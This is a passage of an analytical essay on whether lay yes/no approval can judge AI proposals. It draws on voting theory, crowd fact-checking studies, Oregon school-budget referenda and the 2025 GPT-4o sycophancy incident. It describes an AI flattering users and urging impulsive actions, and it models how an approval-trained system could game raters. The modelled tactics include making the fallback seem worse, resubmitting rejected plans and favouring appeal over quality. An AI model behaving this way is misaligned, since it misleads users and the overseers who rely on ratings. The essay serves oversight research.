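The effective number describes how much the vote share varies, and the chance of a correct majority can be lower than it suggests. When the tone is misleading, the third of residents who rely on it are all wrong and 55% of the others are right, so only 37% of residents vote correctly. When the tone is a good guide, 70% do. The majority of a large crowd therefore follows the tone every time and is right 55% of the time, no more often than a single resident. In a very large crowd, the tone decides the result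 if more than about 9% of residents rely on it, because the others favour the right answer by so little.

By the same arithmetic, an information shortcut can help. If the third of residents who share a cue follow an endorsement that is right 90% of the time, a large crowd is also right 90% of the time. A slanted description sways the crowd in the same way, but nearly every rater sees it.

Voters in real elections read the same news and see the same advertisements, so Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call independence "notoriously violated". They replace it with a weaker assumption, that votes are independent once we hold fixed everything the voters have in common, including the evidence and the description. The probability p that a typical voter is right then varies from question to question. A huge crowd answers correctly when p is above one half and wrongly when it is below, so its accuracy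 equals the proportion of questions with p above one half. They prove that large crowds are fallible but better than small ones, provided questions on which people do well are more common than questions on which they do equally badly.

### When no verdict is correct

*Jury Theorems*, a later chapter by Dietrich and Spiekermann, identifies the theorem's main metaphysical assumption as the existence of an objectively correct option. Many votes don't meet this assumption. Suppose that closing the pumping station saves 60% of residents a little money and leaves the other 40% with weak water pressure for six weeks. If everyone understands the plan perfectly and votes for what suits them, 60% approve. Nobody has made a mistake, but the result shows only how many people benefit. A larger sample would measure that share more precisely without showing whether small savings for some justify a bigger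 nuisance for others. Yes/no approval also hides the difference in stakes, since a mild yes counts as much as a desperate no.

Most ballot measures involve both questions of fact and conflicts between voters' interests. Whether no-fault insurance would have lowered Californians' premiums in 1988 was a factual question, though a hard one. How much drivers in different neighbourhoods should pay was partly a conflict between their interests. Better information could have reduced the disagreement about premiums, but people who agreed on all the facts might still have voted differently because they disagreed about who should pay more.

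Raters who don't live in the city can be right or wrong about whether the older main will hold, but a count of their votes isn't a fair tally of who gains and who loses.

### Lay crowds against professional fact-checkers

News stories are a convenient test because professional fact-checkers can research them and there are far too few professionals to check everything online. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 articles from a set that Facebook's software had selected, largely because they were likely to be misleading or were spreading widely. Three professionals researched the articles, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers also paid 1,128 Americans to rate 20 articles each. These lay raters read only the headline and opening lines and took about 36 seconds per article. Half of them also saw the publisher's name.

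The professionals' accuracy ratings correlated with one another at 0.62, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The average rating of eight laypeople, balanced between Democrats and Republicans and shown the publisher's name, correlated with the professionals' average at 0.58, which was not significantly lower. With 22 laypeople the correlation was 0.66, significantly higher than the correlation among the professionals. This comparison somewhat favours the crowd, because the average of three professionals' ratings varies less by chance than one professional's ratings.

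Individual laypeople often misjudged whether an article was true. But when a crowd of 26 rated one true article and one that was not true, it rated the true one higher 86% of the time. This is close to what raters must do for training, which depends on better items getting higher scores. Ten ratings cost about 90 cents at the researchers' rate of pay.

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Moderating with the Mob*. Every day for 39 days, they took the most popular new article from each of three groups of low-quality news sites and sent each article to professional fact-checkers and about 90 ordinary Americans. Under simple voting rules, crowds matched the professionals' most common verdict less than 63% of the time, while a single professional matched the other professionals 72.8% of the time. Crowds limited to people with high political knowledge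 reached 64%. The best machine-learning methods for combining the votes reached 68% on a set of articles where a single professional reached 69.4%.

In Tech Policy Press, the team that ran the second experiment gives three likely reasons for the difference. Allen and colleagues included articles from mainstream publishers, which laypeople judged better in the team's preliminary work. Many of those articles were also months or years old, so the truth about them was well established. Finally, Allen and colleagues' raters saw only the headline and opening, while the raters of new articles received the full text. Nobody varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell which mattered most.

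An AI's plan is more like the new articles than the old ones, because nobody has publicly checked it yet. False stories also differ from Galton's ox because people write them to be believed, while nobody designed the ox to mislead people about its weight. Plans from an AI trained on approval are like the false stories in this respect, because the training favors whatever people approve.

### A volunteer crowd on social media

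Community Notes, a system on the social network X, lets volunteers write corrections, called notes, to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. An algorithm publishes a note only when people who usually disagreed in the past rate it as helpful. This rule addresses one source of correlated errors, since raters on one political side who share a mistake cannot get a note published on their own.

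The notes seem to be good. A team that included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist checked 205 randomly chosen notes on COVID-19 vaccines and found 97% of them accurate, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. However, the volunteers don't work independently of experts, because they frequently consult professional fact-checks when they write notes, as *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) points out. In addition, about 10% of contributors write 58% of the notes, according to figures cited in *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026).

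The main weakness is how much the crowd misses. *Fact-check?* (2026) compares the notes with verdicts from Grok, an AI model. On every topic, posts Grok judged inaccurate were more likely to have a note than posts it judged accurate. But notes were rare, appearing on 1.9% of posts about sports and 5.1% of posts about technology, the highest share of any topic.

X publishes notes less often on posts that are hard to check. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (Wack, Warren and Alam, 2026) examined 2,250 posts about vaccines for which volunteers had proposed notes. In a survey, 382 participants rated how believable the posts' claims were and how hard they would be to check. X published a note on 9.3% of the posts rated easiest to check and 5.0% of those rated hardest. For posts rated both hard to check and believable, the figure was 4.6%.

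Volunteers proposed as many notes for hard posts as for easy ones, but fewer people rated them. The best note on one of the hardest posts received nearly 25 fewer ratings than the best note on one of the easiest. The number of "not helpful" ratings didn't change significantly, so raters mostly stayed away rather than objecting. Only two participants judged each post's difficulty, and they often disagreed. Such noise usually makes a relationship look weaker than it is. The notes on hard posts also cited slightly fewer sources, so some may have deserved less support.

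When uninformed people abstain, the remaining votes can be better, as in the theory of the swing voter's curse. But abstention had a drawback here, because a note that too few people rate never appears. A developer who lets raters skip hard plans could likewise get many votes on simple plans and very few on the plans that most need judging.

A publication rule based on agreement can also make raters less independent. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) cites an argument that such a rule pressures raters with minority views to side with the majority. Raters can coordinate their votes too. In simulations that Wack and colleagues review, dishonest raters who made up 5% to 20% of the crowd could completely suppress helpful notes on a chosen kind of content.

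### Lay and expert ratings of conversation

It is harder to check whether a reply is kind or useful than whether a news story is true, so researchers usually compare lay ratings with expert ones. Kumar and colleagues did this for replies to people describing personal problems, measuring agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Across 21 questions, the median agreement was 0.33 between the crowd and the experts and 0.58 between pairs of experts. The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd, but the median of its figures for the individual questions is 0.33.

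The crowd's agreement with the experts varied widely by question. It was 0.70 on whether a reply expressed warmth or concern, which a reader can often tell from the words used, but only 0.20 on whether the reply would make the other person feel understood and 0.12 on whether it dismissed their feelings. The questions on which the experts agreed most with one another were mostly not the ones on which the crowd agreed with the experts.

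Averaging lay ratings did not close the gap, but this was a weak test of the wisdom of crowds. The median conversation had only three lay ratings in the set where Kumar and colleagues highlight the averaging. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, three people are only slightly more accurate than one, even when their errors are independent.

In *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), 468 lay online workers judged 900 replies from AI assistants, with about five workers per reply. They rated, for example, whether an assistant corrected a user's false belief or left an important decision to the user. Each worker's scores agreed only weakly with the average of the other workers' scores, at 0.32. An AI judge, OpenAI's o3, agreed with the workers' average at 0.58.

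A model can thus predict a crowd's average opinion better than a typical member of the crowd can, which helps anyone building a reward model, but this doesn't show that the average is right. Sturgeon and colleagues don't treat the workers' ratings as the truth. When they reviewed cases where the workers and the AI judge disagreed, they tended to side with the AI, possibly because the workers lacked knowledge or time.

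### When experts disagree, and when agreement misleads

All of these comparisons use experts as the standard, but experts don't always agree. Jafari and colleagues found systematic differences between their three psychiatrists, who rated AI replies on eight criteria. One criterion was how clearly a reply conveyed its own limits. The strictest psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2 out of 5 on this, including almost all of those that the most lenient psychiatrist gave a 4. The strictest wanted each reply to state explicitly that it came from an AI and not a professional, while the most lenient was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested seeking help.

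The average of a 2 and a 4 is a 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's standard. Hiring more psychiatrists would only give an estimate of how common each standard is among the people hired, and would not make either one correct. A developer who recruited from a different clinic might get a different average. Better evidence about the replies would not settle the disagreement, so it resembles a conflict of interests more than a jury's mistake.

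Agreement can also mislead. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had three trained people and five AI models label the same 2,560 messages from teachers using a list of 72 categories. On a scale where 1 means identical sets of labels, the overlap was 0.52 among the people but only 0.30 between the people and the models, so the models had done worse by the usual standard.

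An education expert then compared pairs of label sets without knowing which source had produced which. When the expert had a preference between a person's labels and a model's, the expert chose the person's 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, a difference that chance could easily produce. In some categories, the people agreed with one another but the expert preferred the models' labels. For messages about English language skills, for instance, the expert endorsed 30% of the disputed labels that people had applied and 61% of those that models had applied. The people seem to have shared a tendency to apply this label too narrowly.

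This is an example of correlated error, because the people shared a habit and their agreement looked like accuracy. But the evidence depends on one expert, and another might have agreed with the people. The three labellers had also trained together, which tends to increase agreement but may have taught them the same mistakes.

### How would an informed electorate have voted?

*Uninformed Votes* (Bartels, 1996) estimated how people would have voted in six US presidential elections if everyone had been as well informed as the best-informed voters. Bartels used surveys that recorded people's votes, their personal characteristics and how well informed they seemed to the interviewer. He based the estimates on a statistical model of how votes differed between well-informed and badly informed people with the same characteristics.

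An individual's probability of voting for a candidate differed by about 10 percentage points on average from the estimate of what it would be if they were fully informed. Many, but not all, of these differences cancelled out in the national total. Incumbent presidents did almost 5 points better than they would have if the electorate had been fully informed, and Democrats almost 2 points better. The method assumes that people who learned more would vote like similar people who already know more, which may be false if the well-informed differ in ways the survey doesn't record.

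Lupia's exit poll allows a rough version of the same calculation for a ballot measure. On the corrected score, support for Proposition 103 differed by 36 points between the least and best informed voters. If the least informed had made up 30% of the electorate, informing them could have changed total support by about 11 points (0.30 × 36), enough to reverse a close result. The direction of the change depends on the measure.

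Another way to judge voters' choice is to wait and see what a measure does. In 2013 the Consumer Federation of America, a group that favours regulating insurance prices, reported on car insurance spending in California after Proposition 103 passed in 1988. Californians spent slightly less in 2010 than in 1989, while average spending nationwide rose by 43%. The voters may have chosen well, but the measure's effect is hard to isolate because a 1988 court decision also restricted lawsuits against insurers in California, and nobody can observe what premiums would have been without the measure.

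It is even harder to assess a measure that failed. California voters rejected Proposition 7, which would have set a target of 50% renewable electricity by 2025. In 2015, the state's legislature adopted the same 50% target for 2030, and three years later it moved the date up to 2026. This is weak evidence that the voters were wrong, because solar power had become much cheaper in the meantime and some environmental groups had opposed Proposition 7 for its drafting, not its goal.

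A state can pass or reject a measure only once under the same conditions, but when plans are small and repeatable, an AI developer can carry out many of them and compare the results with the approval each one received.

### Where lay crowds did well

Crowds have been most accurate on questions with a clear answer. When all three of Allen and colleagues' fact-checkers gave an article the same verdict, a large enough crowd ranked true articles above the others at least 90% of the time. When the fact-checkers disagreed, the figure was 74% to 78%. The subject also seems to matter. Earlier research cited in *Two Fault Lines* found that lay ratings of credibility match those of journalism experts more closely than those of science experts. Laypeople may recognise a sensational headline without training but miss an error in a scientific claim because they don't know the field.

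The crowd's members also need to make different mistakes. In Allen and colleagues' experiment, Democrats, people with more political knowledge, and people who did better on a test of reflective thinking agreed more with the fact-checkers. Yet a crowd of 26 drawn only from the better half by any of these measures was not significantly more accurate than a politically balanced crowd. The weaker raters' errors were varied enough to cancel out, so removing them gained little accuracy, though choosing better raters roughly halved the number of people needed.

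Coarse rating scales don't seem to make lay judgments much worse. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) compares lay ratings of political statements on scales with three, six and about a hundred levels. Agreement with experts was similar on all of them, except in one case with the finest scale. None of the scales was a plain yes or no, but the three-level scale comes close.

Allen and colleagues also assigned articles to raters at random, so the raters couldn't avoid the difficult ones, as volunteers on X can. Nobody rewrote the articles in response to the raters' judgments, so no writer was learning to exploit the raters' mistakes.

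Residents judging the water system's plan would meet these conditions for only part of the question. They know what six weeks of weak pressure would be like, and they would view it differently because their circumstances differ. But they have no experience to help them judge whether the older main can carry the extra load, so they would all rely on the same sentence in the summary.

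## How much does a yes/no vote constrain whoever writes the proposal?

Even voters who judged every plan correctly could only accept or reject the plan in front of them. Political scientists call whoever decides which proposal goes to a vote the agenda setter. A vote limits the agenda setter's power, because a proposal that most people dislike will fail. How much it does so depends largely on what happens after voters reject a proposal.

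### One proposer, one vote and a fallback

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses votes on public spending, such as a school district's annual budget. In its model, a single official proposes an amount and residents vote yes or no. If at least half vote yes, the amount becomes the budget. Otherwise a fallback applies, which the law has fixed in advance and the official can't change. The fallback may be last year's budget or zero.

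Each voter has an ideal budget and likes a budget less the further it moves from that ideal in either direction. She votes yes if she likes the proposal at least as much as the fallback. The official knows everyone's preferences and wants to spend as much as possible, perhaps from a belief in education. So the official proposes the largest budget that at least half the voters will accept.

If two candidates competed over the budget, each would have a reason to move towards the median ideal, the amount that half the voters think too low and half too high. With one proposer, voters can't hold out for that amount because nobody else can offer it.

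Lowering the fallback can let the official win approval for a larger budget. Suppose a voter prefers a proposed budget of 70 to a fallback of 40. She must also prefer it to a fallback of 20, because 20 is further from her ideal than 40 is. The proposal therefore keeps every vote it had and may gain some, so the official can ask for at least as much as before.

Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve, even though the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the old one's condition. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters approve a replacement so expensive that they all would have preferred a cheaper one.

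### A worked example

Suppose a town is deciding how much to spend on its water network, on a scale from 0 to 100. Residents' ideal amounts lie evenly along the scale, each resident votes for whichever option is nearer her ideal, and the fallback is 20. If the proposal is some larger amount y, everyone whose ideal lies above the midpoint between 20 and y votes yes:

percentage voting yes = 100 − (20 + y) / 2

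A proposal of 21 wins 79.5% of the vote, a proposal of 50 (the median ideal) wins 65%, and a proposal of 80 wins exactly 50%. An official who wants the largest amount that passes chooses 80, while a proposer rewarded for the share of yes votes chooses 21.

These numbers are calculated for a hypothetical town. The calculation assumes that everybody votes, knows both options and cares only about how close each option is to their ideal, that the proposer knows how residents' ideals are distributed, that ties pass, and that proposals are whole numbers. A different distribution would change the figures. The pull towards small changes also depends on people noticing that 21 is better than 20, and real voters might not bother to tell them apart.

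The fallback changes what each kind of proposer can do:

| Fallback | Largest proposal that passes | Approval of 50 | Approval of one step above the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 75% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 80 | 65% | 79.5% |
| 40 | 60 | 55% | 59.5% |

Voters may be better off if the official can spend some money without asking them, a result that Romer and Rosenthal call seemingly perverse. In the table, an official who can spend 40 without a vote can raise total spending only to 60. If all spending needs approval, the official can raise it to 100 because the fallback is zero.

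Approval is a poor guide to how much residents gain. At the fallback budget of 20, the average distance between a resident's ideal and the budget is 34. A budget of 50 reduces that distance to 25, but a budget of 21 reduces it only to 33.4. A budget of 80 leaves the average at 34 and changes only which residents are unhappy. Of these three proposals, 21 gets the most votes, because a resident's vote counts the same whether they gain one unit or thirty. Under the training formula with β = 0.1, an AI that was equally likely to propose 21 and 50 before training would become about 1,600 times as likely to propose 21 as 50.

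### Did school officials use the fallback as a threat?

Oregon's school budgets nearly met the model's conditions. Officials proposed a budget, residents voted on it, and the state constitution set the fallback if they rejected it. The fallback depended on what the district had spent in 1916, so it varied widely for reasons that had little to do with current needs. In many districts it was too low to run the schools, and in some a failed vote closed them for several months.

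Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 Oregon school districts that voted in 1971. They estimated that a district needed a fallback of about $211 per student to keep its schools open. Officials whose fallback was just below that amount proposed budgets 14.3% higher than officials whose fallback was just above it, after adjusting for income, tax cost and students per family.

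Part of the officials' power came from voters misunderstanding the fallback. State grants counted towards it, but voters behaved almost as if the grants didn't exist. If they had known about the money, nearly all the districts would have been above the line. So an agenda setter benefits when voters believe the fallback is bad, even if they are wrong.

*The twilight of the setter?* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, 2017) reports a further test, based on a change in Oregon law. Before 1987 the fallback was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990 a "safety net" guaranteed each district at least as many dollars as it had spent the year before. The paper finds that the safety net made officials much less able to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. Because the rule changed for the whole state, the result can't be due only to long-standing differences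 between districts with high and low fallbacks, though other conditions in Oregon may have changed in the same years.

The fallback was milder in New York, where a district that lost the vote could still pay its teachers but might have to cut activities such as school sports. In *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987) examined 544 New York districts in the 1975–76 school year. Voters rejected 142 budgets on the first attempt.

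An official who asks for as much as voters will accept should get close to 50% of the vote, while one who proposes what the median voter wants most should usually win by more. On first attempts, the yes vote averaged 64% in districts with fewer than 3,000 students and 49.9% in districts with more than 6,000. On second attempts, it averaged near 50% in districts of every size, which suggests that the officials who lost had mostly asked for a lot.

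Another explanation for the difference between large and small districts is that large districts contain a wider range of opinion, which also lowers the yes vote for a moderate budget. Romer and colleagues concluded that this was the main effect of size. Their data do show that voters punished overreach. A budget 11% above the level the model predicted for a district lowered the expected yes vote from 53.4% to 49.8%, which turned an expected win into an expected loss.

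### A lower pass mark

Proposers also adjust their proposals to the share of votes they need. In 2000 Californians passed Proposition 39, which lowered the share needed to approve most school construction bonds from two-thirds to 55%. In *Relaxing Electoral Constraints in Local Education Funding*, Grosz and Milton (2022) compared the affected districts with other local governments, using data on more than 4,000 local elections. The average proposal grew by 59%. Support fell by less than the required share did, and the amount of funding voters approved more than doubled.

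So school boards used some of their new freedom to ask for more and kept the rest as a safety margin. Besides lowering the pass mark, the new rules restricted when districts could hold these votes and how much tax they could charge.

The extra spending may still have been good for the public. In *How Political Institutions Shape Education Spending*, Biasi, Lafortune and Schönholzer (2025) analysed 7,511 bond votes in eight states. They estimate that voters prefer extra classroom space while school districts prefer upgrades such as athletic facilities. But their simulation suggests that if California had kept the two-thirds rule, student achievement would have grown 19% less, with little difference in house prices. These figures depend on their model of how districts and voters behave. If the model is right, the two-thirds rule blocked some projects residents didn't want, but also some that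 would have helped their children.

### What happens after an AI rater says no?

A resident's vote against a school budget has a definite consequence, but when a rater rejects the water system's plan during training, usually the only result is that the next item appears. She still has to compare the plan with something, so she imagines what would happen without it.

The system can influence what a resident thinks will happen if the proposal is rejected. In the worked example, a proposal of 80 gets 50% approval if residents know the fallback is 20. If the summary leads them to think the fallback is zero, the same proposal gets 60%. Training would reward a summary that makes the fallback look worse, much as Oregon's officials benefited from voters who overlooked the state grants. A developer could reduce this advantage by writing the description of the fallback without the system's help.

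Once the system is in use, voting no has real consequences, which may become more serious as people come to depend on the system. At first, residents who reject a plan can leave the work to the city's engineers. If the city later dismisses those engineers, rejecting a plan may leave it with none, and residents will have reason to accept plans they would once have refused. Keeping the engineers would act like Oregon's safety net, even in years when nobody needs them.

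### When voters can't see what they are voting on

Romer and Rosenthal assumed that voters know exactly what the official has proposed. Lupia (1992) dropped that assumption in *Busy Voters, Agenda Control, and the Power of Information*. In his model, voters know the status quo but can't observe the content of the proposal, so they have to rely on what they believe about the proposer.

In this model, the agenda setter proposes its own ideal. Votes can't depend on details that voters don't see, so a compromise wins no extra support. If voters learn what the agenda setter wants, they can predict the proposal and reject it if they dislike it, but the agenda setter still gains nothing by offering a more moderate one.

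Suppose the official in the worked example has an ideal of 95 and proposes it. If residents knew the amount, only 42.5% would vote for it, and it would fail. Now suppose residents can't see the amount and think it equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A resident at the median expects it to be 25 units from her ideal. The fallback is 30 units away, so she votes yes. About 55% of residents vote yes, and 95 passes, although it is further from the median ideal than the fallback is.

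Cues about a proposal can restore some of the voters' influence. If getting on the ballot is expensive, nobody will pay for a trivial change, so voters who are happy with the status quo can infer that the proposal is probably too drastic for them. A reliable endorsement can show, for example, whether the proposal would raise or lower spending.

Lupia used laboratory elections to test how charging the proposer to compete affects the outcome. The option that an informed majority would have chosen won 22 of 40 elections (55%) when voters had no information, 69 of 80 (86%) when the proposer had to pay, and 37 of 40 (92.5%) when voters had full information. The cost probably helped partly by discouraging proposals. Participants cast only 289 votes across the 80 elections with a cost, compared with 246 across the 40 without one, and Lupia counted the status quo as the right outcome whenever nobody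 challenged it. The share of individual votes that matched what the voter would have chosen with full information rose only from 67% without the cost to 73% with it.

An AI can generate a million proposals with almost no effort, so a rater learns very little from the fact that it made one. If raters see only a summary, two different plans with the same summary get the same approval. Training on that approval can improve the summary, but it doesn't push the system toward the better plan. That choice would depend on how the system behaved before this training and on any other rewards it receives.

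### What is a second attempt worth?

After voters reject a proposal, they may face it again. New York holds about 750 school budget votes a year, and a district that loses can put a revised budget to a second vote. Evdokimov (2022), in *The Coase Conjecture and Agreement Rules in Policy Bargaining*, reports that each year from 2015 to 2019, between 0.7% and 2.4% of first budgets failed, as did 16.7% to 33.3% of revised budgets.

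A second attempt is most useful to a proposer who isn't sure what voters want. For example, with the fallback again at 20, the official might think the median voter's ideal is equally likely to be 30 or 50. A median voter at 50 would accept up to 80, while one at 30 would accept only up to 40. With one attempt, the official does best on average by proposing 80, which passes half the time and gives an average outcome of 50. With two attempts, the official can propose 80 and then, if that fails, 40, which raises the average outcome to 60.

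That calculation assumes voters don't think ahead. A median voter whose ideal is 50 will reject 80 if she expects a second proposal of 40, because 40 is closer to what she wants. To win her vote on the first proposal, the official can ask for no more than 60, which is as far from 50 as 40 is. The average outcome is then 50, the same as with a single attempt.

*Sequential referenda with sophisticated voters* (Rosenthal and Zame, 2022) uses a more general model and finds that a second chance to propose never makes the agenda setter worse off. Whether it helps depends on what voters want and whether they think ahead. In some cases voters' foresight removes the benefit, and in others the agenda setter can exploit that foresight to do even better. Voters sometimes gain too, because a second attempt can allow a proposal to pass that both sides prefer to the fallback.

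*Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) studies a proposer who keeps making offers to someone who can refuse them. If both are patient, the proposer may lose most of its bargaining power, because the other side can wait for a better offer. But under some conditions, the proposer can do as well as if it could commit to its future offers in advance.

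Real officials have been less strategic than these theories suggest. In Ladha and colleagues' Oregon data, 42 of the 111 districts lost their first vote. Of those, 16 resubmitted the same budget, 3 raised it slightly, and only 10 cut it by more than 2%. Ladha and colleagues found no clear evidence that officials used the size of a defeat to adjust their next proposal, though 42 districts are too few to rule it out.

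All 42 budgets eventually passed, 25 of them on the second attempt. Part of the reason may be that different people voted. In a Michigan district that Ladha and colleagues discuss, voters rejected a budget and then approved the same one at a second election. Turnout had risen, especially among women with school-age children, who tended to support the budget. They probably came to vote because the schools might close.

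Defeats don't seem to have a lasting effect either. In New York, a district whose voters rejected a budget one year was neither more nor less likely to see a rejection the next, according to Ehrenberg, Ehrenberg and colleagues, in *Why Do School District Budget Referenda Fail?*

An AI in training gets far more attempts than these officials. Its raters don't know that a revised version may follow, so they can't hold out for one. In this they resemble the voters who don't think ahead. When officials faced those voters, a second attempt raised the average outcome from 50 to 60.

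Repeated attempts can also get an unpopular plan approved by luck. If 45% of residents support a plan, a random panel of 101 has about a 16% chance of approving it. If the system can resubmit the plan to ten separate panels, the chance that at least one approves it is about 83%. A developer who lets the system act on any approved plan therefore also has to count the earlier refusals.

### Do rival proposals help?

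In the worked example, the official can get 80 approved because residents can't vote for anything between 80 and the fallback. If someone else could propose 50 and residents chose directly between 50 and 80, 50 would win with 65% of the vote. It would also beat 21, with 64.5%.

*Propose or Vote* (2025) analyses a procedure that uses this kind of competition. Each member of a group either makes a proposal or votes on the proposals of others. If the number of members is odd, there is only one equilibrium, an outcome in which nobody would gain by acting differently. In that equilibrium, the median member proposes her own ideal and everybody else votes. The analysis relies on a rule that a proposal wins if it would beat every other one head to head.

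Rival proposals don't have this effect if people give each one a separate yes or no. With a fallback of 20, residents who judge 21, 50 and 80 separately approve them by 79.5%, 65% and 50%, so the smallest change still gets the most approval. To choose 50, residents would have to compare the proposals with one another, as a ballot with several options allows. In training, too, adding more plans to a set that raters judge one at a time doesn't remove the advantage of a plan that changes little.

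An agenda setter has little reason to offer voters alternatives. In *Some Simple Tests of Rational Voting and Agenda Setting*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2014) derived the prediction that an official who may put either one or two budgets on the ballot should put up only one. They tested it on Oregon elections from 1980 to 1983, when the rules on the number of budgets changed abruptly.

An AI can easily write many alternatives, but they may all be much alike. If every one proposes a budget of 80, residents are no better off than with a single proposal. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a system in which AI representatives deliberate on behalf of people. The system prompts a model to write 15 candidate statements that each take a different approach to a question. When the researchers told the representatives to start from their own user's viewpoint and avoid bland common ground, the proposals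 were two to three times as diverse as with the usual prompt. The instructions given to a single model can therefore determine how much choice people have.

### Does the system have aims of its own?

An AI trained only to maximise the share of yes votes would have no reason to use the official's threat. In the worked example, it would propose 21. If the fallback were zero, it would propose 1, even though 80 would then pass with 60% of the vote. Residents would get a series of small, popular changes and miss most of the benefits of a better plan.

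But developers often reward other things alongside approval. Meta's chatbot, for example, received separate rewards for helpfulness and safety as well as for predicted hearts. Suppose the water system's score is the log-odds of a yes plus a small bonus for each unit of spending, perhaps because its developer sells the equipment. With a bonus of 0.02 per unit, spending 21 units still scores highest. With a bonus of 0.025, spending 100 units scores highest, even though 60% of residents reject it.

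The best proposal jumps from one end of the scale to the other because each further unit of spending reduces the log-odds of approval by less as the proposal approaches 80. Beyond 80 the reduction per unit grows again, but the larger bonus still outweighs it. If the developer refused to carry out any plan with less than 50% approval, the system could propose spending no more than 80, like the budget-maximising official. A pass mark therefore matters most when the system is rewarded for something other than approval.

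An instruction can also supply such a reason. In the experiments in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), the model GPT-4.1 plays an agenda setter who makes the only final offer to three voting representatives. The instructions tell each representative to get as much as possible for its own constituency. Under majority rule, a plan can pass even if it leaves one constituency worse off than under the fallback, an outcome the researchers record as "harmful exclusion". Under unanimity, that constituency's representative could block the plan.

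A yes/no vote may work better for deciding what a proposer is allowed to do than for picking the best plan. Heese's *Referenda and Partial Commitment in Policy Making* compares procedures in which many people answer a binary question and their answer limits a decision-maker's options. The procedures with the best guaranteed result for the decision-maker let the public authorise or block an extreme policy and leave the rest of the choice to the decision-maker. For the water network, residents might vote on whether the system may ever cut off a whole neighbourhood for repairs, while the city's engineers choose among the ordinary plans. If residents voted no, the engineers would still make a competent choice among those plans, so the system could not get the extreme plan approved by making the alternative bad.

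## What happens when an AI is optimised for lay approval?

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that ran its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI later admitted that the update had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see the problem. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

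OpenAI trained the model on several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the ratings probably increased the sycophancy.

The incident doesn't isolate the effect of thumbs data, because the same update also changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but changes like these can still reward flattery in combination. Suppose the main reward subtracts one point for a flattering answer, and each of three changes adds back 0.4. Flattery then lowers the score under any one or two of the changes but raises it by 0.2 under all three, so testing each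 change separately would not reveal the problem.

Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used the chatbot. These users liked the new version. The update also did well on the company's automated tests, but none of the tests it relied on for release decisions measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

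The user test was unlikely to catch the problem, because it measured much the same thing that the new reward had trained the model to increase. A version that people liked more would pass whether it had become more useful or more flattering. Timing made this worse, because someone who hears that a poor business idea is brilliant can press thumbs-up at once, but has no reason to go back and change the rating after losing money. In its shorter statement, OpenAI said the main cause was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

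### Quality and appeal

A short calculation shows how approval can rise while quality rises much less, or falls. Let the approval score of a plan for the water network be the sum of two parts:

approval = quality + appeal

Quality is how well the plan serves residents. Appeal is everything else that wins a yes, such as a confident tone or a soothing summary. Suppose quality and appeal are independent and normally distributed across the plans the system might propose, with variances of 1 and 4, so that the standard deviation of appeal is twice that of quality.

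The variance of approval is 1 + 4 = 5. The covariance between quality and approval is 1, because quality is one of the two parts of approval and is unrelated to the other. For normal distributions, the expected quality of a plan with a known approval score is the covariance divided by the variance, times the score:

expected quality = (1 / 5) × approval

A plan that scores five units above average on approval is, on average, one unit better and four units more appealing than a typical plan.

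The training formula gives the same ratio. Training raises the average of each part by that part's covariance with approval, divided by β, so quality rises by 1/β, appeal by 4/β and approval by 5/β. Training on approval therefore improves quality in this case, but inefficiently. If the developer chose the plan with the highest approval from 100 random plans, that plan's quality would be about 1.1 units above average, compared with about 2.5 if the developer chose directly by quality.

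Quality and appeal may also be negatively correlated. A careful plan may list more risks, and a plan that ignores the state of the older main may sound simpler. If their covariance is −1.5, the variance of approval is 1 + 4 − 3 = 2, and the covariance between quality and approval is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Expected quality is then −0.25 times approval, so it falls by one unit for every four extra units of approval. The plan with the highest approval out of 100 would, on average, be worse than one picked at random.

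| Covariance of quality and appeal | Quality gained per unit of approval | Approval of the best-approved plan of 100 | Quality of that plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| −1 | 0 | 4.3 | 0 |
| −1.5 | −0.25 | 3.5 | −0.9 |

Approval rises in every row, so a developer who watches only approval can't tell whether the plans are getting better. Users' enthusiasm for the GPT-4o update was equally consistent with all three rows.

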